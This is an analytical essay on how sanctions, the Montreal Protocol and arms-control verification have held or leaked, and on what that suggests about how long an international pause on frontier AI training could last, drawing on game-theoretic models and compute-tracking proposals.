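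In Dizaji and van Bergeijk's main model, Iran's imports fell for four years, investment and output per person for five, and government consumption for seven. Iran's score on a standard scale from autocracy to democracy rose at first, but the rise was statistically significant only in the first year. After about seven years the effect had turned negative, though not significantly. The published version, *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2013), finds a significant rise for two years.

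This avoids the problem of easy targets dropping out, but the shock is a poor substitute for an embargo because oil income can recover by itself after prices fall, whereas an embargo is meant to keep it low. Part of the economic recovery in the model may therefore come from the shock fading rather than from Iran adapting to it.

The sanctions were also meant mainly to limit Iran's nuclear programme, not to move the country towards democracy. The oil boycott began in 2012, and Iran accepted limits on the programme in 2015. That was later than the model's political effect would suggest, but the model still predicted lower output at that point.

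There is other evidence that Iran adapted. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that trade sanctions raised production in some of its agricultural sectors by up to 30 percent. Such adaptation makes an embargo less painful without anyone breaking it, so a sanction can lose much of its force even when the leaked share is low.

### Trading partners and aid donors

Targets adapt more easily with outside help. In Cato Unbound's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies*, Bryan Early summarises his study of nearly a hundred American sanctions imposed between 1950 and 2002. He took the cases from the HSE data and added a new measure of which third countries greatly increased their trade with a target after sanctions began.

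Help from just one such country made a sanction 30 percent less likely to succeed in a given year. A 10 percent yearly chance of success, for example, would fall to 7 percent, and the chance of success over ten years would fall from 65 to 52 percent.

Changes in foreign aid had a smaller effect on success. When a target's aid rose by about $230 million in a year, the sanction was 9 percent less likely to succeed and 41 percent more likely to end in failure. A fall of the same size made success 9 percent more likely and failure 30 percent less likely. Early's aid figures cover official development assistance, a category that Western donors defined, so they may miss much of the aid that the Soviet Union gave its allies.

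Early also estimated that a typical target without outside help is most likely to give in between the fourth and tenth years. In the HSE count, most successes come in the first two years. The two findings can both be right, because the HSE count mixes easy and stubborn targets, while Early's estimate describes one typical target over time. His result is some evidence that damage accumulates when nobody relieves it.

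The 30 percent figure probably overstates the trading partners' effect. Opening a new trade route takes money and effort, so merchants prefer targets that look likely to hold out, and some of these sanctions would have failed anyway.

Felbermayr and colleagues cite estimates that third countries on average trade less with a target, because senders put pressure on them. For Cuba, this indirect loss was significantly larger than the loss from the American sanctions themselves. Russia found more willing partners in China and India, which bought 26 percent of its crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75 percent in early 2023.

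A later study of trade from 1950 to 2006 uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. After adjusting for other differences, the study finds that during the Cold War America's allies traded no more with sanctioned states than other countries did. After 1991 they traded roughly 15 to 20 percent more in most versions of the model. Early's finding that close allies are the likeliest to help a target may therefore describe the later period better than the earlier one.

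In the same model, third-country trade showed no clear trend as sanctions aged during the Cold War. After 1991, it fell by about 0.8 percent for each year the target had been under sanctions, or about 8 percent over ten years. Under the adaptation argument, this trade should have risen. However, the decline is small, and an average can hide one or two partners that matter a great deal to the target.

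Trade between sender and target often stays low for a long time, sometimes even after the sanction ends. However, Felbermayr and colleagues find that the effect varies with the type of sanction, the industry and the time since imposition, so no single curve describes how it changes over time. They also warn that the usual statistical methods give biased results when senders both impose and lift sanctions during the study period.

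### Coalitions that do not enforce

The early statistical tests did not find that sanctions by several states succeeded more often than sanctions by one, even though they have stronger economic effects and leave the target fewer outsiders to trade with. Daniel Drezner attributes this to coalitions breaking down over enforcement. Each member's companies want to resume trade before their competitors do, and a government that gives in to them can hope that the others will keep up the pressure.

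An ad hoc coalition can do worse than a single determined sender because the target sees members drop out and learns that it can benefit from waiting. Drezner found that cooperation was more effective when an international organisation supported the sanctions. Such an organisation can tell members what the others are doing, and it gives governments a reason to refuse companies that ask for special treatment. But it may also tolerate violations, as the Security Council did when it knowingly let Jordan continue buying oil from Iraq.

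*When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2015), by Navin Bapat and Bo Ram Kwon, examines how sanctions affect companies in the country that imposes them. Strict enforcement hurts the target, but it also costs those companies sales that foreign competitors may keep after the sanction ends. A government may therefore announce a sanction but enforce it laxly, as Britain did when Shell and BP supplied Rhodesia.

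Their argument implies that the sanctions that could hurt a target most are often the ones a sender is most tempted to neglect. If a sender's companies provide 60 percent of a target's machinery, a strict ban would do great damage, but it would also give their competitors a large market. If they provide 5 percent, enforcing the ban would lose the sender little business, but it would also do the target little harm.

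Felbermayr and colleagues report that sanctions usually cost senders little and not for long. But a loss that is small for a whole economy can be severe for a few companies, and those companies have good reason to lobby, which may explain why senders worry so much.

### Sanctions that outlast their effect

Governments find sanctions easier to impose than to lift. Vlasova gives several reasons in *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them*. Leaders do not want to admit that earlier sacrifices were wasted, and they fear that backing down would make their next threat less credible. Coalition members must also agree on when to stop. Vlasova illustrates the argument with historical cases and counts of active sanctions but does not test it statistically.

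Early's results support the same conclusion. One major trading partner made success 30 percent less likely in a given year but made the United States only 7 percent more likely to give up. The lower chance of success therefore led largely to extra years of sanctions. Some sanctions last mainly because they cost the sender almost nothing. In the GSDB, 5.4 percent of the sanctions imposed in the 1950s are still in force, a higher share than for any of the next three decades.

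Sanctions appear to be getting shorter, but most of the difference may come from when the data end. Sanctions that began in the 1950s and have since ended lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for those that began in the 2010s. The data end in 2023, so a sanction imposed in 2015 could have lasted at most about eight years, and the average leaves out the longest sanctions of the 2010s because they had not ended by then.

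A sanction's effects can end before or after its repeal, so a dataset that uses the repeal date as the end can misstate how long they lasted. Rhodesia could buy the oil it needed during most of the embargo against it. Trade that a sanction has disrupted, on the other hand, may take years to recover after the sender lifts it.

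## Monitoring, penalties and rewards that made restrictions last

A single country willing to keep trading can undermine a sanction, so governments have tried helping such countries comply, punishing them if they refuse, and compensating them for their losses. The customs missions around Yugoslavia during the Bosnian war and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, both have good reputations. States that lost trade by obeying UN sanctions asked for compensation, mostly without success.

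### Customs officers around Yugoslavia

On 30 May 1992 the Security Council banned nearly all trade with Serbia and Montenegro, the two republics left in Yugoslavia, because of their part in the war. Neighbouring countries, which had traded heavily with them, asked for help enforcing the ban. An international conference in London agreed in August, and the first three Sanctions Assistance Missions (SAMs) began work in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania in October, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Copenhagen Round Table on United Nations Sanctions* (1996).

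The foreign customs officers in these missions advised the host country's officers and could not stop a truck themselves. But they could check its papers through SAMCOMM, a communications centre in Brussels linked to national customs services and the UN sanctions committee. If a driver arrived at the Hungarian border with diesel bound for Macedonia through Serbia, the officers could ask SAMCOMM whether the committee had approved the load and whether the Macedonian buyer existed. Japan had accepted South African papers for Rhodesian chrome at face value, which would have been harder to excuse if such a service had been available.

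The missions had 35 customs specialists at an early stage, according to The Independent's *Serbian barges flout UN blockade*. By mid-1995, according to Stremlau's *Sharpening International Sanctions* (1996), about 250 professionals worked in seven countries, and many goods were still getting through.

### Permits on the Danube

At first, the sanctions were violated most on the Danube. In April 1993, six months after the missions began, GAO's *Implementation of U.N. Economic Sanctions* (1993) found that petroleum was still reaching Serbia and that investigators suspected hundreds of other violations. Serbia also retaliated against neighbours that enforced the ban, detaining six ships bound for Romania to make the Romanians let oil through.

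Much of the trouble came from cargo that was supposedly only passing through Serbia. In November 1992 the Security Council required permits for some goods in transit. It also told states to treat any vessel with a Yugoslav majority owner as Yugoslav, whatever its flag. Stricter rules took effect at midnight on 26 April 1993. A vessel needed the committee's permission to carry goods through Serbia on the Danube. Officials also had to monitor it between the Hungarian town of Mohács and the Bulgarian and Romanian ports downstream of Serbia.

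On 1 May 1993, the Los Angeles Times' *Tougher Danube River Monitoring Plugs Leaks in Yugoslav Embargo* reported that the river beyond the checkpoint was empty, although tankers had been forcing their way past UN monitors only days before. The eight patrol boats sent by the Western European Union, a defence organisation, cannot explain the change because they became fully operational only on 19 June.

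This is the clearest observed effect on traffic, though it covers only four days at one checkpoint. Lawful barges had also stopped, so the drop overstates the effect on smuggling. Lawful traffic later returned. The committee approved 95 percent of applications for transit shipments on the Danube, according to the United Nations' *Yugoslav Sanctions Committee Submits Final Report to Security Council and Is Dissolved* (1996).

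The sea was easier to close than the land borders. Western warships challenged about 74,000 vessels in and around the Adriatic between 1992 and 1996 and caught six trying to break the embargo. Oil came in overland from Macedonia and Albania. David Owen, who had ordered the inquiry into Rhodesia's oil and was now the European mediator, called those borders virtually open.

Exemptions were another weakness. Requests to the committee rose from 2,000 in 1992 to 34,000 in 1995. Stremlau cites a UN employee's estimate that the committee approved more than $30 billion of goods in 1994, and a SAMCOMM report that barely 2 percent reached the approved destination. The gap must include many permits that companies never used, not just goods that smugglers diverted, because $30 billion was probably more than Serbia and Montenegro's whole output that year. Relief convoys did better once officers sealed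 trucks at loading and checked the seals on arrival.

The officials who met in Copenhagen in 1996 called the sanctions "remarkably effective" and thought they might be the main reason Serbia accepted the Dayton peace agreement in November 1995. Most of them had helped run the operation, and the main text of their report gives no traffic figures. NATO had also bombed the Bosnian Serbs shortly before the talks.

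The sanctions may have had an earlier success in August 1994, when Serbia's government closed its border with the Bosnian Serbs to everything except food, clothing and medicine. In September it let foreign civilians monitor the crossings, and the Security Council suspended some sanctions within a week of Serbia agreeing to this. Serbia could then lose that relief if it reopened the border, and the monitors could tell the Council if it did.

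### Trade penalties and payments for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol resembles a suspension more than an embargo, because its parties agreed to stop making and using certain chemicals themselves. The best known were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. A country that did not join could in principle have taken over the market.

The treaty therefore restricted trade with countries that had not joined. From 1990 its members could not import CFCs from these countries, and later they could not sell CFCs to them or buy their CFC-filled refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could still make CFCs but would find fewer and fewer customers.

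The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals an extra ten years to comply. Under later amendments, rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did within about two years.

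Like other exemptions, the longer deadline led to smuggling. In the mid-1990s smugglers took newly made CFCs from countries where production was still legal and sold them in the United States and Europe, often labelled as recycled. Russia, which had no such extension, missed the 1996 deadline. The other parties restricted its exports, and donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production around the end of 2000.

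The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty between sovereign states lasts only if it enforces itself. No member should gain by leaving, and the other members must want to impose the treaty's penalties. Stopping CFC imports from non-members met the second condition fairly well, because it hurt non-members and also kept the members' own factories from losing business to them.

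Some countries had little temptation to break the restrictions. American officials estimated in the 1980s that controlling CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run and bring benefits of well over $1 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country acted. Poorer countries weighed the costs and benefits differently, and penalties and payments could influence their decisions.

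Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 10 and benefits it by 4, and that staying out of the treaty costs it 1 in lost trade for every country already in. Before counting lost trade, joining leaves the country 6 worse off. With five members it stays out, but with seven it joins, which makes staying out more expensive for the next country. If the fund pays 3 of the cost, joining becomes worthwhile with only four members. Once every country has joined, members no longer need to apply the trade penalty.

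By 2009 every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol, which fits Barrett's account but does not prove it. Parties rarely had to use the trade ban, and chemical companies were developing affordable substitutes in the same years. Countries might have given up CFCs even without a penalty, though more slowly.

### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

CFC-11, used mainly to make foam, was banned worldwide from 2010. Its concentration in the air kept falling after 2012, but more slowly than it would have if all production had stopped. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions had been growing since about 2013. MIT quotes Matt Rigby, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Bristol, on how surprising their report was.

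Rigby's group then looked for the source. Stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma Island in Japan recorded spikes whenever the wind blew from nearby industrial regions, and these spikes had grown since 2013, according to the University of Bristol's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*. The researchers used weather data to simulate where each plume had come from, and traced most of them to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

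*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise in emissions. The rest remained unexplained, partly because many regions had no monitoring station close enough to detect their emissions. Illegal production was probably larger than emissions, since much of the gas stays in the foam it is used to make and leaks out over decades.

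So detection took about five years, and finding the location took another year. With a five-year lag and the payoffs used earlier, a party keeps cooperating only if it values next year's payoff at least 87 percent as much as this year's. A government might meet that condition, but a foam company with access to a cheap illegal ingredient and a competitor nearby probably would not.

Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, according to The Conversation (2019), and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their level before 2013. The authorities had begun to act before scientists published the location of the emissions in 2019, so publication cannot have caused the whole fall. The global finding of 2018 and journalists' visits to factories that summer probably sped it up.

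No public evidence shows that the Chinese government ordered the production. It could punish the companies without admitting to a breach of its own. The Multilateral Fund had also agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. In 1968, the British government had more to lose by exposing Shell and BP.

### Article 50 and the states that asked for help

Under Article 50 of the UN Charter, a state with "special economic problems" caused by Security Council sanctions may consult the Council about them, but the article gives it no right to compensation. Before 1990 the only notable claim came from Zambia, which received some extra aid, though far less than it had lost because of the sanctions on Rhodesia.

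Twenty-one states, including Bangladesh, Jordan, Romania and Uruguay, asked for help over the sanctions on Iraq. The Security Council passed their requests to its sanctions committee. The committee decided that it was not an economic body and published the petitions with a standard appeal for voluntary aid. Stremlau writes that most of the states got nothing, while an American-led group that paid for the war helped Egypt, Jordan and Turkey. Yemen was left out as punishment for supporting Iraq.

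Seven neighbours of Yugoslavia then asked for help, as did Uganda, which had lost a road-building project. The Council again referred them to a committee, and countries in the region complained that the aid was inadequate and arbitrary. An official total of the losses would be hard to trust, because a 1994 United Nations report lists the affected countries' own estimates, which it describes as unadjusted. The customs missions had also seen enough smuggling to give donors reason to doubt some claims.

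In the General Assembly, poorer states proposed a permanent trust fund with compulsory contributions. The major Western powers objected that it would cost too much and restrict the Council's freedom to act. In January 1996 the Assembly settled for asking the secretary-general to study the problem "within existing resources".

The Council reduced the problem by choosing narrower sanctions. *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions* (Cortright, Lopez and Gerber, 2001) notes that all new UN sanctions since 1994 had been targeted, for example at weapons, particular commodities or leaders' bank accounts. Concern for civilians in Iraq motivated this shift at least as much as the neighbours' losses did. The Council returned to broader restrictions in 2016 and 2017, when it banned large parts of North Korea's trade.

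Compensation did not stop the leaks over Iraq. Jordan and Turkey were among the few states that received it, and they became two of the main routes for Iraqi oil. They received the aid for their support in the war, and it did not depend on what later crossed the border. The Multilateral Fund is a better test of whether payment secures compliance, because it paid for specific factories to change over or close, which was never tried under Article 50.

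### Inspectors can learn too much

Rivals often refuse monitoring that could help a restriction last. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why a country might do so even if it doesn't intend to cheat. Inspectors who can confirm that it has no hidden weapons may also learn where its other weapons are and how to attack them. A deal needs enough inspection to reassure one side without exposing the other to attack, and sometimes no level of inspection can do both.

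This can happen in the earlier model, where cooperation is worth 5 a month more to each party than rivalry. Parties with a monthly discount factor of 0.8 must discover a breach within about three months. If that requires inspectors inside military bases, and the host loses 6 a month from the secrets they learn, the host is better off without an agreement. Inspectors who stay outside might reduce that loss to 2 a month but take six months to find a breach, which is too slow.

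Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as their main case. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing the inspectors even after most of his banned weapons were gone, and this looked like proof that he was hiding weapons. He obstructed them because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help the United States overthrow him. American intelligence did use the inspections to gather information, and some of the sites that American and British aircraft bombed in December 1998 belonged to those services.

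Under the theory, strict monitoring can still be possible in some cases. The customs missions inspected trucks in neighbouring states that had invited them, and the instruments that detected CFC-11 were in South Korea and Japan. Neither revealed much about any country's defences. Strict monitoring is hardest when the banned activity happens in the same buildings as work the country has good reason to hide.

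### Which tools have evidence behind them

Only the first three tools in the table preceded a measured fall in breaches or suspect traffic. The next two were in place while a restriction held fairly well, but their contribution is less clear.

| Tool, strongest evidence first | What happened | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement from outside, followed by national enforcement | CFC-11 emissions from eastern China returned to their earlier level by 2019 | decades for the stations; a year to trace the source |
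| Secondary sanctions on banks | India's sales of listed goods to Russia fell 95% within about two months of a warning | months, or weeks once the law exists |
| Permits for Danube traffic | barges disappeared from one checkpoint within days | nine days' notice, with monitors already in place |
| The ozone treaty's trade ban and fund | all UN members joined and CFC production nearly ended | months to open the fund; years to convert factories |
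| Sanctions Assistance Missions | the UN committee judged compliance good, but smuggling continued | about four months after the sanctions began; over two years to reach full size |
| Compensation under Article 50 | two of the states that received aid became major conduits | no permanent fund was ever created |

I rank the Danube permits below the threat to banks because the newspaper's evidence on the permits covers only a few days, while India's trade figures cover many months. The ozone fund might deserve a higher place if we could separate its effect from that of cheaper substitutes. I would put monitoring without a penalty near the bottom, because North Korea exceeded its oil cap year after year while the Panel of Experts reported on it. I would not rank OPEC+'s compensation schedules much higher, because members can keep postponing the cuts.

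The nine days on the Danube are a misleading guide to speed, because customs officers had by then been in the region for half a year and the patrol boats took another eleven weeks from the decision to full operation. National law can take longer still. The Council allowed only 30 days for reports on how governments were applying the Iraq sanctions, compared with seven months for the 1977 arms embargo on South Africa, and many states had no law under which to act. Stremlau suggested that the UN draft model laws and resolutions in advance.

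## Estimates of how long a pause on frontier AI could hold

States have never jointly paused AI training, so nobody can measure how long such pauses last. Published figures range from about a year and a half to decades. The shortest comes from a game-theoretic model of when rivals would keep to an agreement. The longer ones come mostly from proposals for how long a pause should last or could be made to last. The figures also rest on different assumptions about what happens to chips and algorithms during the pause.

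### How a pause weakens when everyone complies

Developers train AI models by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, and measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP). A pause might forbid runs above a certain size, or stop work on anything more capable than today's best models, known as frontier models.

Companies may go on building data centres for their customers during a pause. If their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) doubles every six months, it grows by about 5 percent in two weeks, fourfold in a year and 64-fold in three years. A country could then resume training on a far larger scale than when it stopped, without having broken any rule.

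Better algorithms also weaken a fixed compute limit over time, even if nobody votes to change it. On a common estimate, they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much. If efficiency kept tripling every year, developers could match it with a legal run after about 15 months. After five years, a legal run would achieve what now takes 243 times the limit.

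A legal limit on training alone does not prevent models from reaching frontier-level performance. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained below such a limit can reach that level if its operator uses more compute on each answer, for example by having it make many attempts.

One reply is that researchers find better algorithms largely by testing them, and tests need compute, so a halt would also slow algorithmic progress, though it is uncertain by how much. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, as in one of the models below, cutting experimental compute by 90 percent would reduce the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to about 1.42, and a 99 percent cut would reduce it to 1.12. The true relationship could be weaker, especially if existing AI models can suggest improvements that need little testing. The reply also fails if a pause bans only the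 largest training runs and lets companies use the same chips for experiments. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) accepts that governments may have to restrict algorithmic research as well.

### Nineteen months in Gan's model

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause but might advance in secret. The follower starts six months behind the leader and progresses partly through its own research and partly by learning from what the leader has already done. Learning from the leader supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first but contributes less as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months, rather than six, to catch a leader that had stopped.

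If the follower secretly restarts during the pause, the response window is the time the leader has to discover the breach and respond before the follower catches up. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, so a secret programme that begins later has more compute and catches up sooner. The window falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

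Each country receives a payoff of C if both comply, R if both race, and T if it advances and the other fails to respond in time. Gan calculates these payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country and full control of the technology is worth 4. If both comply, they share control equally, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a deduction of 0.2 each, so C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the risk is 40 percent and the deduction is 0.8, so R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. If one country advances and the other fails to respond in time, the first gains full control with a 20 percent risk and the same 0.8 deduction, so T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

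Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month. The chance that they miss it for a whole window of w months is e^(−mw). If they find it in time, both countries race. A country therefore complies if

C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)T,

which is the same as

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

The chance of timely discovery must be at least (T − C)/(T − R), which is 32 percent. The same ratio sets the threshold in the basic repeated game.

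Monitoring costs each country η for each unit of m, and a country will accept this cost only if it still does better than in a race. That requires m ≤ (C − R)/η. With η = 27, the limit is 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's window drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breach, but the monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the pause.

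| Version of the model | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never supportable |
| A country needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | never supportable |
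| Equal countries, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal countries, where a six-month lead is decisive | never supportable |

The model stops applying at 31.8 months, the figure in the second row. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, so at that point the follower has too little time left to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

Gan says that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and that his dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates are sensitive to the risks he assumes. When he uses the much higher risk of catastrophe from his own simulated race, about 80 percent, cooperation can be supported only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the follower knows that the leader would rather tolerate a breach than restart, because racing is so dangerous.

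The model's standard for deterrence is also low. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, it would succeed 51 percent of the time at the start of the pause, so a government that wanted better than even odds of catching a breach in time would not sign on these terms.

Another assumption may make the dates too early. Gan treats a country as having lost its position once its rival passes the level at which both had paused. But in his simulation, even a follower that cheats for the whole 36 months does not reach the final milestone first, because the leader restarts on schedule and overtakes it. If only the final milestone matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat. Gan also leaves out repeated renewals of the agreement, which could make cooperation easier by giving each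 side more to lose.

### A decade without new training chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired pause", according to Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper article that Mint published in English, three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, write that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

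The plan and the equipment embargo on China rely on the same bottleneck, ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. These depend on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. There are bottlenecks later in production too. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites an estimate that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Inspectors at packaging plants would therefore see mostly AI chips, while those at logic factories would have to pick them out from chips for many other products.

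This concentration may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that tracking new chips would become much harder if production spread to more factories or became possible in smaller ones. It describes existing chips as harder to track than new ones. This would be a problem in the early years of a hardwired pause, because chips that can train models would remain in data centres until manufacturers had made enough replacements. Governments would have to register nearly all of these existing chips, including the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably taken into China.

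William Fithian, a statistician and co-author of the working paper, told Nautilus that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable current models, on more than 100,000 chips over about four to six months. He argues that a government could hardly hide a project of that size, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Both the United States and China would have to take part for the pause to last ten years.

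Commercial incentives might help a pause last. A chip built around one model is a poor investment when a better model arrives within months, but a pause would keep it useful for years. Its makers would then profit from extending the pause. So might the developers of existing models, since no new competitor could train a better one, although Eichengreen and colleagues warn that regulators would have to stop those developers from exploiting their position. OPEC members that invest in new wells have the opposite incentive. However, Nvidia and other makers of training chips would lose sales and have good reason to lobby against the pause.

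### Five years, or decades

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a longer timetable in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In Gan's account, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited data centres. Semafor says the pause lasts "a couple of years", but Gan's more specific dates put it at five.

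Pausing at such a high level of capability could make the agreement harder to keep. *AI breakout time* argues that current models already speed up work on their successors, so a pause at a higher level leaves less time before a cheating party reaches dangerous capabilities. With the same compute, research in Gan's model is ten times as fast at the top-expert level as at the level where his own pause begins. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, also favours stopping earlier. Those who prefer to wait say human-level AI would help with safety research.

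The AI Futures Project chose a long pause because it thinks safety research needs the time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the project that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He was answering Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) make a milder proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which is to limit how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven surge in AI research by about a year, which they consider too short.

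Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Their proposed agreement would halt the development of superintelligence until it could proceed safely, which could take "potentially decades". It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. It would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

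MIRI researchers believe these measures would be technically sufficient if states adopted them today. They are less confident that the measures would be sufficient later, because AI may advance or developers may find new methods. They also think an agreement between only the United States and China would hold until the next most advanced country caught up, probably in a couple of years. A halt lasting decades would therefore require nearly every state to join or the members to suppress development elsewhere.

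### Where the extra years come from

Gan's compute keeps doubling during the pause, whereas a hardwired pause would stop the growth of training compute and eventually reduce it. His formula for two equal countries gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With a 12-month window at the start and his assumed payoffs, cooperation is supportable until month

(1/γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1) / (e^(6.89γ) − 1)],

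where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which is half the growth rate of compute. Gan counts only compute, but a programme whose algorithms become twice as efficient gains about as much as one that doubles its chips. The table treats the two as equivalent and uses the efficiency gains calculated earlier.

| What grows during the pause | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| Compute doubles every six months and efficiency triples every year | 8 |
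| Only compute grows, as Gan assumes | 12 |
| Training chips are fixed, but efficiency still triples every year | 15 |
| Chips are fixed, and 90% less experimental compute slows efficiency gains to a factor of 1.42 a year | 41 |
| Chips are fixed, and 99% less experimental compute slows gains to a factor of 1.12 a year | 124 |

Freezing the number of chips adds little if algorithms keep improving at their old pace, but also halting nearly all experiments extends the pause to about ten years. This result matches the hardwired proposal partly by luck, since it depends on Gan's payoffs and the square-root assumption, and no government's interests stay the same for ten years. Still, the calculation suggests that a decade is plausible only if experiments nearly stop too. The hardwired plan would reduce experimental compute as old training chips went out of use, though Eichengreen and colleagues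 would allow some compute for declared research in internationally governed centres.

### How large a secret project inspectors could find

Longer pauses also depend on secret projects remaining large enough to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, divide enforcement into controlling known chips, preventing anyone from acquiring new ones outside the system, and detecting hidden computing capacity. They consider detection the weakest of the three. They estimate that a pause is enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though the threshold could be higher if the owner tries to hide the chips.

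If a run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, tripling efficiency every year would cut that to 10,000 in about two years. At a gain of 12 percent a year, the same cut would take 21 years. Both times are probably somewhat low, because Astra's chips are likely to be faster than H100s and a project that advanced the frontier would need more chips.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with access to offices, messages, code and records of chip use. They could check compliance with restrictions that can't be verified by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. But they would also see much of what a rival most wants to know, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control. Gan's monitoring cost covers only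 resources, not this loss of secrecy, and the two together could be enough to prevent an agreement.

Inspectors could do little about knowledge that has already spread. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that governments should therefore control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop its development. This objection is strong against an attempt to keep algorithms secret but weaker against a halt on training, because someone who knows how to build a frontier model still needs the chips to train it.

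### Deciding when training can resume

Plan A sets a restart date, while MIRI's agreement would end when developers could build superintelligence safely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed an intermediate version in which developers would accept common limits until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that companies could game the measure. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would use a domestic pause only until the government had rules under which training could resume.

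A milestone is useful only if rivals can agree on whether they have reached it. The country that expects to lead after the restart has reason to say the safety research is finished, while its rival has reason to ask for another year. Countries that think the milestone will never be reached may stop complying, as Saddam Hussein did when he decided that the Security Council would never lift its embargo. A fixed end date avoids the dispute over the milestone but could arrive before the research is done.

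In the usual theory, cooperation unravels when everyone knows the end date. In Gan's model, a known date makes the last few months safer, because a secret programme no longer has time to overtake the other side before it restarts. The results differ because Gan assumes that a country gains from cheating only if it overtakes the other. If a smaller head start at the restart were also valuable, both countries would again be tempted to begin early.

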